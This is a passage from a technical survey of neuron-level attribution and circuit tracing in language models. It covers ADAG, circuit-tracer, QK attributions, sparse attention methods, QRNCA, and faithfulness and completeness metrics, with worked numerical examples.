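Random signs can reduce this problem. The program gives each logit a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed logits, runs a backward pass and squares each node's score. The average over many passes approaches the sum of the squared contributions, which can't cancel. For the "Rome" and "Paris" neuron, the square is 0 when the two signs match and 1.44 when they differ. The average is 0.72, or 0.36 for each logit. This method loses the direction of the effect and takes several passes, but with hundreds of targets it could still take far fewer passes than scoring each target separately.

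Several GPUs can each hold a full copy of the model and process different texts or targets, exchanging little data. If they all work on one long text, each also needs its own copy of the saved streams. Eight GPUs would cut the 12 hours for 1,000 targets to about an hour and a half.

### ADAG's systems benchmark

Arora and colleagues' earlier implementation called the gradient function once for each target, one call after another, which left much of the GPU idle. A systems appendix to the ADAG paper lists the changes in the new version:

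- Plain PyTorch hooks now read the neuron activations, replacing an extra library called nnsight.
- The program no longer makes the CPU wait for the GPU where it doesn't have to.
- Calculations that used to need several backward passes, such as one for each layer's scores, now use one pass and keep the stored values for later use.
- The Jacobian calculations, which include the edge weights, run in larger batches.
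- The program can process several prompts on each GPU and divide a dataset among GPUs.
- It can also place different layers of one model on different GPUs, which allowed the team to trace Qwen3 32B.

The appendix benchmarks runtime and peak memory on short questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Transluce, the organisation that maintains the code, gives these results for 50 of them with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 80 GB H100 GPUs:

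| Prompts per batch | Seconds per prompt, 1 GPU | Seconds per prompt, 2 GPUs | Peak memory, 1 GPU | Peak minus 16 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 11.2 | 16.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 2 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 17.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 22.1 GB | 6.1 GB |
| 8 | 15.1 | 8.0 | 40.9 GB | 24.9 GB |

A second GPU nearly halves the time, as expected when the GPUs work independently. Batching four prompts on one GPU cuts the time by more than half, probably because a single short prompt doesn't use the GPU's full capacity.

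At eight prompts the program slows down again. Transluce attributes this to memory pressure, but peak memory use is only about half of the GPU's capacity. Memory use beyond the weights grows about 15-fold from two prompts to eight, close to the 16-fold increase that quadratic growth would produce. One possible cause is that the program pools the targets of all the prompts and computes a gradient for every target-prompt pair, though most of these gradients would be zero. That would waste both time and memory.

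In the largest run in the appendix, Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts in about 6 hours on four GPUs, with four prompts per GPU at a time. This comes to 8.6 seconds of GPU time per prompt, close to the 10.0 seconds in the table. The prompts were all short, so we can infer little from these times about long documents. If the memory does grow quadratically with the number of prompts, batching several long ones would take an especially large amount of it.

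### How circuit-tracer limits its targets

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for the method of Ameisen and colleagues. The library replaces the MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It runs one backward pass for each feature or logit and stops gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors.

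Unlike ADAG, circuit-tracer keeps the logits separate. By default it traces the smallest set of most likely next tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Users can also choose another target, such as the difference between two logits.

PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes a packaged version that processes 256 targets per batch by default and allows at most 7,500 features, so a full graph takes about 30 batches. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 256 gradients of the residual stream would take 17 GB of memory at 8,192 tokens and 275 GB at 131,072, so the default batch size suits only fairly short texts.

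The limit on features matters because their number grows with the length of the text. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token in their own models. At that rate, a text reaches 7,500 features after about 75 tokens, and a text of 8,192 tokens would have about 800,000. A full table of edges between those 800,000 features would take 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that when the interpretability site added Qwen3 4B to its hosted version, it limited prompts to 64 tokens until it could reduce memory use.

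Transcoders take up memory too, and are often much larger than the model they describe. So by default, circuit-tracer keeps on disk the decoder that turns features back into MLP outputs, and loads it to the GPU only when needed. The packaged version can also move parts of the model to CPU memory or disk during attribution, which reduces peak memory but takes time. An alternative backend supports more models but is slower and can't offload the model during attribution.

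Hanna and colleagues' library is built for models that fit on a single GPU, and they tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. ADAG works on the model's own neurons, so it has no transcoders to store, and it can split a model across several GPUs. But almost every neuron is active at every token, so ADAG has to filter targets by score instead of dropping inactive ones.

### What a fixed threshold discards

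ADAG applies the threshold of 0.5% of the target before computing any edges. In Arora and colleagues' earlier study, the same threshold left 257 neurons for the question about Dallas, so a few hundred backward passes were enough to connect them.

The threshold's strictness depends on the size of the logits. If the top five logits add up to 100, a neuron needs a score of 0.5 to pass. A neuron that adds 0.4 to the logit for "Rome" and nothing to the other four misses the threshold, although it raises the odds of "Rome" against each of them by about half.

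In a long text, contributions can also spread over many tokens. Suppose a guidebook mentions the Colosseum 100 times, and the same neuron contributes 0.2% of the target at each mention. The neuron contributes 20% in total, but the filter treats each position as a separate node and discards all 100, while keeping another neuron that contributes 0.6% at a single token.

Conservation makes this worse as the text gets longer. If no scores in a layer are negative, at most 200 nodes in that layer can reach 0.5% of the target, whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000. With negative scores, more than 200 nodes can reach it, but the threshold still doesn't adjust to the number of nodes.

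If a lower threshold retains ten times as many nodes, the edge calculations take ten times as many passes and produce up to 100 times as many edges. Summing each neuron's scores over all positions before filtering takes almost no memory and would retain the Colosseum neuron. A second sum, of absolute scores, would also retain neurons whose positive and negative contributions cancel. But the program would then need a way to choose which of each retained neuron's positions to trace.

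The packaged version of circuit-tracer prunes by cumulative influence instead, keeping the nodes that together account for 80% of it. The number of nodes kept therefore depends on how widely the influence is spread. But it prunes after computing the edges, so it saves no backward passes. In the original method, Ameisen and colleagues typically removed about 90% of the nodes this way and lost 20% of the explained behaviour.

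Filtering first can also hide connections between the neurons that remain. Suppose one retained neuron affects another only through 300 intermediate neurons, each contributing 0.1% of the target. The filter removes all 300. The program also stops the gradient at every MLP block between the two retained neurons, so the direct edge between them is zero and the graph shows no connection.

To keep such connections, the program could stop the gradient only at the retained neurons and let it flow through the others. The edge would then include every route that passes only through discarded neurons, but this would use up much of the compute saved by skipping the MLP blocks. A check that uses less compute is to add up the direct edges into each retained neuron, including those from the token embeddings, and compare the total with the neuron's activation. Any difference is the net contribution of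 the neurons that the filter removed.

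## How does a neuron's influence travel across a long input?

A neuron that fires on "Colosseum" on the first page of a guidebook can affect the answer "Rome" at the end only through attention.

### From one token to another

Neuron $i$ has activation $h$ at position $j$, so it adds $h\,d_i$ to the stream there. At a later position $t$, an attention head gives position $j$ the weight $A_{tj}$, passes the stream at $j$ through its value and output matrices, and adds the result to the stream at $t$. Write $M$ for the product of those two matrices. A neuron $k$ in a later layer, with gate vector $g_k$, then gets the following addition to its gate value:

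$$h\,A_{tj}\,\frac{g_k \cdot M d_i}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_t},$$

where the two $\sigma$ are the normalisation factors at the two positions. The up value changes in the same way, with $u_k$ in place of $g_k$.

Text length affects the attention weight more than the other factors. Suppose the activation is 0.88 and the fraction is 1.5. If the head puts 90% of its attention on "Colosseum", the later neuron's gate value rises by 1.19. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, the gate value rises by only 0.0013. But a neuron that fires equally strongly at 400 of those tokens adds 0.53 in total. So a neuron can affect a distant position if a head puts most of its attention on the neuron's token, or if the neuron fires at many tokens that a head averages.

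### Input attribution and output contribution

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that activate it most and by the logits its down vector would raise directly. Both descriptions focus on the token where the neuron fires, a limitation that Arora and colleagues call locality bias. Their ADAG system instead gives each neuron a two-part attribution profile.

The **input attribution** divides the neuron's activation among the tokens of the text. For a neuron with activation $a$ and a token $i$ with embedding $x^{(i)}$, it is

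$$\text{Attr}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x^{(i)}}.$$

The **output contribution** has one entry for each logit being explained:

$$\text{Contrib}_j = a\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial a}.$$

Both derivatives follow RelP's rules. A neuron at the token "in" might have an activation of 1.2, of which 0.9 comes from "Colosseum", 0.2 from "is" and 0.1 from the other tokens. Its output contribution might be +0.4 for "Rome" and −0.1 for "Paris". A list of the neuron's most activating tokens would show only "in".

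ADAG uses the profiles to group neurons that play similar roles. It compares two neurons' input attributions by cosine similarity, does the same for their output contributions, sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. If two neurons respond to the same tokens (0.9) but affect the logits differently (0.1), the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary mean would be 0.5. This keeps a neuron that promotes "Rome" apart from one that suppresses it, even when "Colosseum" activates both.

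### How far influence reaches in 128 tokens

Arora and colleagues used the profiles to measure locality in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For input attribution, they picked 128 random neurons from each layer, 4,096 in all, and used the first 128 tokens of each of the first 1,000 documents in FineWeb, a collection of web pages. For each neuron, they found the 20 texts with the strongest activations, both positive and negative, and measured how much of the attribution came from nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less in deeper layers.

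To measure output contribution, the team took the first 100 documents, again cut to 128 tokens. At every position, they computed every neuron's contribution to the logit of the actual next token and recorded the position of each layer's top contributor. In layer 0, the first layer, the top contributor was at an earlier token more than half the time. In later layers, the top contributors were closer to the prediction.

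The two results are consistent because a neuron in an early layer has few attention layers before it and many after it, so its causes are near and its effects can be far away. The reverse is true for a neuron in a late layer. No attention follows the MLP in the last layer, so the only neurons in that layer that can contribute to a prediction are those at the position of the prediction.

"More than half" is less than chance would give, though. At the hundredth token, 99 of the 100 possible positions are earlier. If the top contributor's position were random, it would be at an earlier token about 96% of the time, averaged over a text of 128 tokens. So even in layer 0, the current token has far more than its share of top contributors. Because longer texts have more earlier positions, the proportion of distant top contributors could rise with length even if the typical distant neuron's effect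 stayed equally strong.

The cut at 128 tokens, about 500 characters of English, also limits what the experiments can detect, because no neuron can be more than 127 tokens from its effect. We can't tell from the results whether influence fades after 200 tokens or persists for 20,000. The input experiment also used only the texts that activated each neuron most, so a neuron's weaker, more typical activations may depend on different tokens.

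### The first token's share

In later layers, most of the input attribution went to the first token, a marker that the software puts at the beginning of every text. Arora and colleagues suspect that this token acts as an "attention sink". A head's weights have to add up to 1 even when no token in the text is relevant to it, and many heads put the surplus on the first token. Arora and colleagues exclude this token from their profiles and from the results above.

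When the marker is excluded, the percentages are shares of the remaining attribution. For example, if the marker receives 60% of a neuron's attribution and the eight preceding tokens receive 20%, those eight account for half of what remains.

The marker is excluded with good reason, since crediting it is much like crediting a constant and gives little information about which words mattered. No token comes before the marker, so its activations are identical in every text, and a head that attends to it receives the same vector each time. Only the amount of attention varies. But what made a head attend to the marker rather than to "Colosseum" may be the important part of the computation, and the profiles leave it out because RelP treats attention weights as fixed.

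### Why a head attended to a token

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much this can hide. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This edge shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended there.

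Their remedy uses the fact that the matching score between two positions, before the softmax, is a product of two residual streams with a matrix in between:

$$s_{tj} = r_t^\top W_{QK}\, r_j .$$

If each stream is a sum of parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of parts. Each pair has one part from the position that attends (the query side) and one from the position it attends to (the key side). Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. In the "Colosseum" example, a matching score of 6 might consist of 4.5 from "asks where something is" paired with "landmark", and 1.5 in total from three weaker pairs.

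The parts in their work are sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, plus a bias and an error term. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already examined how individual SAE features contribute to attention in this way. MLP neurons would also work as parts, but there are far more of them. A head with 20 MLP layers before it has 286,720 neurons on each side, which makes 82 billion pairs for one head and two positions, while a hundred active features on each side make 10,000 pairs. A program could avoid scoring every pair of neurons by scoring each key-side neuron against the whole query, with one dot product per neuron. Arora and colleagues say they haven't yet studied QK attributions for MLP neurons.

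A researcher also needs to know which head carried the influence. A route from a neuron in layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B to one in layer 20 can go through any of 32 heads, or bypass them all, in each of 17 attention blocks. That allows about $6 \times 10^{25}$ routes, before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid tracing so many routes by placing SAE features at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer and they can divide it among that layer's heads. However, the steps through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear.

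For the "Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers reduced those features on the key side of the chosen heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They made this change only inside the matching step. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they also froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They think the other heads otherwise compensate for the change, as in the Hydra effect.

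In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a banana is a given colour, either yellow or red. In both cases, the features that register whether the statement is plausible get their input from the token "banana", and the input features don't clearly explain the different answers. The difference is in which heads carry the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matches and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would have shown an edge from "banana" in both cases, but not the comparison between the colour and the fruit.

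QK attributions explain a matching score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues name this as a limitation, since they still have to look for important competing positions by hand. The limitation becomes more serious as inputs get longer. If "Colosseum" has a score of 6 and one other position has a score of 0, "Colosseum" gets a weight of 0.998. With 10,000 other positions at 0, its weight drops to 0.039, although its QK attributions are the same.

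Competition also changes the error in gradient-based scores. In the two-position example, attribution patching estimated the neuron's effect on "Rome" at 0.035, about a fortieth of the true effect of 1.46. With 10,000 competing positions, the true effect falls to 0.08. The slope is steeper there, so the estimate rises to 0.52, almost seven times the true effect.

### Replacing attention or making it sparse

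Other researchers replace the attention blocks with modules that are easier to trace. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a module trained to reproduce an attention block's output. Lorsa has many more heads than the original block, but only a few are active at each token, and each adds to the residual stream along a single direction. A Lorsa head can therefore be a node in a graph, much like an MLP neuron.

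The method of Ameisen and colleagues replaces only the MLP blocks. In 2026, Shu and colleagues, of the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, combined transcoders with Lorsa and called the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs contain transcoder features in place of the model's own MLP neurons. For each attention node, the site lists the features that contributed most to its matching scores, singly and in query-key pairs. The transcoders and Lorsa modules are part of the Llama Scope 2 release, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026.

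*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that most attention weights become zero, then traces how attention carries influence between transcoder features. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2, and 3.4 times fewer heads. These reductions would matter most on long texts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. But at 8,192 tokens the paper tested only whether the model could still retrieve information, not whether its retrieval could be traced, and it leaves interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open question. Any explanation also applies to the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

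None of these methods scores single MLP neurons over thousands of tokens. FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, which are built for long inputs, score input tokens. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) traces single neurons with RelP in a much larger model, Gemma 3 27B, but on a short prompt.

### Neurons that respond to a whole passage

Some neurons depend on hundreds of tokens at once, none of which is important on its own. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, mostly by calculating from the model's weights.

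The method starts by separating position from content. For a first-layer head at position $n$, the attention weight on position $i$ is approximately

$$A_{ni} \approx \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention that position $i$ would get if all the tokens were identical, and $c(x_i)$ adjusts it for the actual token. For a typical text, this approximation puts only about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions.

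The denominator is an average of $c$ over the text. If a head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens and $c$ doesn't vary much, this average hardly changes from one text to another, just as the average of many dice rolls stays close to 3.5. Gibson found six heads like this. He measured their denominators on one "calibration text" and then treated them as constants.

With fixed denominators, each word in the vocabulary has a fixed effect on each neuron, which Gibson calculates from the weights. The six heads' combined contribution to neuron $k$ is then a weighted sum over the text, $\sum_i p_i\,C_k(x_i)$, where $C_k(x_i)$ is the effect of word $x_i$ on that neuron. To find neurons sensitive to context, he looks for those that at least 20 different words strongly affect.

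This selected over 100 neurons. Neuron 704, for example, responds to British and Commonwealth English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "London" raise its input, and "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from its activations there.

He then compared the calculated contributions with the real ones on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. The approximation works less well on texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the". It consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron for religious texts when the input was the Bible. Computer code also gave unusual denominators. The test covers what the six heads contribute to a neuron's input, which only partly determines its activation.

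These neurons don't necessarily contradict ADAG's finding that the eight preceding tokens explain neurons in the first three layers well. ADAG averaged over random neurons in a different model, while Gibson searched for unusual ones. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in its first layer, so a few hundred exceptions would have little effect on such an average.

Attribution is difficult here because no single token matters much. If 500 tokens each supply 0.2% of a neuron's input, a tool that highlights the top five accounts for only 1% of that input. Changing one "colour" to "color" would barely affect neuron 704, but changing the spelling throughout the text would affect it noticeably. Gibson's shortcut doesn't yet help with models like Llama. It covers only the first layer, and Llama encodes positions by rotating the queries and keys, so how much more a head attends to one word than another can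 depend on where the words are.

### Adding scores over positions

Adding up a neuron's scores over the whole input finds neurons that have a small effect at many tokens. With a zero baseline, the sum estimates the effect of switching the neuron off everywhere. But the sum favours neurons that are always active. A neuron that contributes 0.001 at each of 10,000 tokens gets a total of 10 and outranks one that contributes 5 at "Colosseum" alone. Using each neuron's average activation as the baseline would remove much of this constant contribution.

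A long answer requires a similar choice, because a neuron has a separate score for every generated token. Suppose three neurons affect an answer of four tokens:

| Neuron | Scores for the four tokens | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.5, −1.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 1.0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

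Each column ranks the neurons differently. The sum is useful for finding general influences on the answer, such as its language, while the largest value is better for finding what produced one particular fact. One backward pass can compute the plain sum, but the other two require a separate score for each token.

Another natural target is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This target gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure about. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the token's probability. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.98 and a later "the" has 0.5, the factors are 0.02 and 0.5, so a neuron that raises the logit of "the" scores 25 times as high as one that raises the logit of "Rome" by the same amount.

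All of these sums leave out the influence a neuron has through the tokens the model generates, which become part of the input for the rest of the answer. If a neuron changes the first word from "No" to "Yes", the rest of the answer changes too. The gradient can't capture this influence, because choosing a token is a discrete step and the backward pass treats the generated text as fixed. To include it, a researcher has to change the neuron and have the model write the answer again. When Arora and colleagues studied harmful medical advice, they traced only the first token of the response, then changed groups of neurons and judged the complete new responses.

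*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also traces only part of a long output. It applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. These graphs use transcoder features as nodes and can include only influences on the selected tokens.

### Turning a long answer into one letter

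*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) avoids combining scores by turning each question into a multiple-choice question. Its method, QRNCA, takes the wrong options from other answers in the same field and instructs the model to reply with only a letter. The target is therefore the probability of a single token, however long the answer is.

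QRNCA scores each neuron with integrated gradients, raising its up value from zero in 16 steps. With the gate held fixed, this gives the same score as raising the activation itself. QRNCA adds up the scores from three versions of the prompt, each with the options in a different order. It then lowers the scores of neurons that appear for many questions and keeps the top 20. Finally, it removes any neuron that appears for more than 30% of the questions, which leaves about 13 to 15 neurons per question.

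Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 552 school-level questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. They doubled the selected neurons' activations or set them to zero, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Each value in the table is this change divided by the change for unrelated questions, so a value of 1 means the neurons were not specific to their question.

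| Neurons changed | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| QRNCA, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Earlier attribution method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Most active | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Changing the selected neurons also flipped between 12.6% and 24.8% of the model's answers, compared with at most 0.3% for random neurons. The ratios in the table need careful reading because a tiny effect on unrelated questions can make a ratio large. The language neurons overlapped much less between languages than the subject neurons did between subjects, which probably helps explain their higher ratios.

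Removing the common neurons makes a large difference because of the recasting. When the target is the letter "B", neurons that promote "B" score highly whatever the question is about. One removed neuron in the last layer promotes tokens such as "B", "Bill" and "Bureau". Others promote punctuation or words like "and".

Recasting also changes the task, because the model only has to recognise the answer among the options instead of producing it. Neurons involved in planning or phrasing a long answer therefore wouldn't be expected to score highly. The scores may also depend on the wrong options, since telling "produce ATP" from "make glucose" requires different knowledge than telling it from "Paris". Because the tests use the same multiple-choice format, they don't show whether the selected neurons affect an answer the model writes freely.

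The multiple-choice format also adds its own computation. Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku picks an option partly through heads that attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. When they reduced those features on the right option and added them to a wrong one, the model switched to the wrong letter. Some of the neurons that QRNCA finds may therefore help the model mark and look up the right option, which it doesn't need to do when it writes out an answer.

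## Do the highest-scoring neurons really drive the output?

An attribution score only estimates a neuron's effect on the output, and checking that estimate requires an intervention. An experimenter keeps the activations of the highest-scoring neurons, replaces those of all the others, and measures how much of the target output remains.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

A circuit is a set of nodes that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. Write $m(M)$ for the target in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the target when every node takes its replacement value, and $m(C)$ for the target when only the nodes in circuit $C$ keep their real activations. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as

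$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the whole target.

The counterpart replaces the circuit and keeps everything else, written $\overline{C}$:

$$\text{Leftover}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

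A good circuit has a leftover near 0, because the model can't produce the target without the circuit. Arora and colleagues call the leftover "completeness," a word other papers use for conservation.

Suppose the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". This difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every node replaced, 3.3 with only the circuit kept, and 0.9 with only the circuit replaced. The faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80, and the leftover is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.11.

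Either test alone can mislead. If either of two neurons can produce the answer on its own, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 but also a leftover of 1. If the answer needs both neurons, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect leftover of 0 but a faithfulness of 0.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because most models contain neurons that lower the logit of the right answer. If the circuit leaves those out and the target rises to 6.0, the faithfulness is 5.5 / 3.5 = 1.57. Averaging can hide such excesses, so a circuit that doubles the target on half of the sentences and destroys it on the other half can still have a faithfulness of 1.

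### What replaces the other neurons

The replacement values can completely change the result. Suppose three neurons affect the choice between "are" and "is". Neuron A favours "are" in every sentence, B tracks whether the subject is plural, and C responds to "parent" in either form. The table shows their contributions to the target and the results of testing the circuit that contains only B.

| | Real value, "The parents" | Zero | Average over singular and plural sentences | Contrasting input, "The parent" |
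|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target with every neuron replaced | | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Target with only B kept | | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Faithfulness of B | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With zeros, B has to account for the full target of 6, including the general preference for "are". With averages, B no longer has to account for A. With the contrasting sentence, B has to account only for the difference between singular and plural, and does so perfectly.

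Even the choice of sentences for the average matters. If they are all plural, B's average is 3, the same as its real value. Keeping B then makes no difference, so its faithfulness is 0.

### The subject-verb agreement study

Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits on a benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used for SAE features. The benchmark has four sentence templates, and in each one the model must choose a verb form that agrees with the subject.

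| Template | Example prompt | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

These prompts are two to six words long. Arora and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each template, they averaged each node's score over 300 training pairs, made a circuit from the highest-scoring nodes, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

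With IG, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed that gap and needed one backward pass instead of 10. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect results on both tests.

"The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens, including the start marker, and therefore about 2.75 million neuron nodes. A circuit of 200 contains about one in 14,000 of them. But the test replaces only MLP neurons, while the attention blocks keep computing from whatever is in the residual stream. The 200 neurons are enough to produce the right verb only when all the attention heads are still running.

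Activations probably beat outputs partly because a neuron's down vector spreads its contribution over 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit of output coordinates has to keep many of them to preserve one neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues also found that activation scores had a wider spread and more outliers, so a few top-scoring activations could account for more of the target.

The selected neurons mostly make sense for the task. In a 500-node circuit for the "secretaries" template, the nodes at the subject and the preposition were generally middle-layer neurons related to the noun's grammatical number. The nodes at "cars", just before the verb, were late-layer neurons related to the verb's grammatical number. One neuron in layer 19 appeared at three positions, with scores of 0.151, 0.037 and 0.091.

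In the unpaired version of the study, which computed scores against zero, MLP activations still needed much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than IG. Both results also held when the test replaced nodes with zeros instead of averages. This version is only slightly closer to ordinary text, because the sentences still came from the templates and the target still compared the two verb forms.

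The team repeated the paired study with Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. In the 2B version, circuits of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and their results were close to those for SAEs of two sizes. The 9B version showed the same pattern.

The paper is inconsistent about its replacement values. It defines faithfulness using averages, but an appendix describes the agreement tests as using the contrasting sentences. In the toy example, this choice makes the difference between 0.75 and 1.00.

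### How many edges does the circuit need?

Arora and colleagues also tested the edges among the top 1,000 neurons by keeping only the strongest and dropping any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. RelP with stopped gradients did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, reported as 10% of the candidates.

The 10% figure doesn't match the paper's count of up to 500,000 candidates per example, since 100,000 is 20% of that. The 10% may refer to all 999,000 ordered pairs of neurons. Half of those pairs run backwards, so they can't be edges, and leaving out pairs within a layer would raise the true share above 20%.

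Either way, 100,000 edges is a lot for a prompt of at most six words. The 200 neurons that gave near-perfect results have at most 19,900 edges among them. From the description, the test also seems to have replaced the dropped neurons, not individual edges. If so, it shows that strong edges help to identify important neurons, but it doesn't directly check the edge weights.

### Neurons or learned features?

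A small circuit is easier to understand only if its parts are understandable. The usual argument for SAEs and transcoders is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. For example, the highest-scoring neuron in the "secretaries" circuit has its strongest positive activations on the English word "it" and its strongest negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

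The case for neurons is that they are the model's own parts. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so SAE circuits often need an extra node for the error, and nobody can say what that node represents. The SAE also takes up memory and has to be trained, so following a model through its own training takes a lot of compute. Arora and colleagues argue that the benefit of SAEs is unknown, because recent circuit research hasn't compared learned features with neurons chosen by the same attribution method. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, compared their features with neurons chosen by activation size.

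The agreement study compared neurons with SAE features on circuit size, and neurons did about as well. It doesn't settle whether people can interpret the neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Polysemantic neurons may be easier to interpret if we consider how strongly they fire. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also responded to others. But the activations for each concept formed often bell-shaped distributions with little overlap. For example, a neuron's activation might be around 1 for texts about Roman landmarks and around 3 for texts about cooking. An experimenter could then set it to zero only when its activation is between 0.5 and 1.5, which should leave its activations on the cooking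 texts unchanged. Haider and colleagues report that intervening on such ranges did much less damage to other concepts, and to the model's general performance, than switching off the whole neuron.

In a long document, one neuron can fire at thousands of tokens, so a single total over all positions could mix several of its roles. Keeping a separate total for each range would take little extra memory, but someone would first have to find the ranges.

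Another option is to treat groups of neurons as the units. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, collected the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a small weighted group of the model's own neurons. The entries of $Y$ are nonnegative and give the strength of each feature at each token, so they show which tokens a feature came from.

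To test whether these features affect the output, Shafran and colleagues amplified them one at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then graded the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the feature's concept. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the neuron groups scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that computes a direction from labelled example sentences. The tests used fewer than 500 features per layer, so it's unclear how well the method would work with the many thousands of a typical SAE.

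The groups overlap in an informative way. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. (The exceptions were that Thursday's neurons slightly raised "Wednesday", and Saturday's slightly raised "Sunday".)

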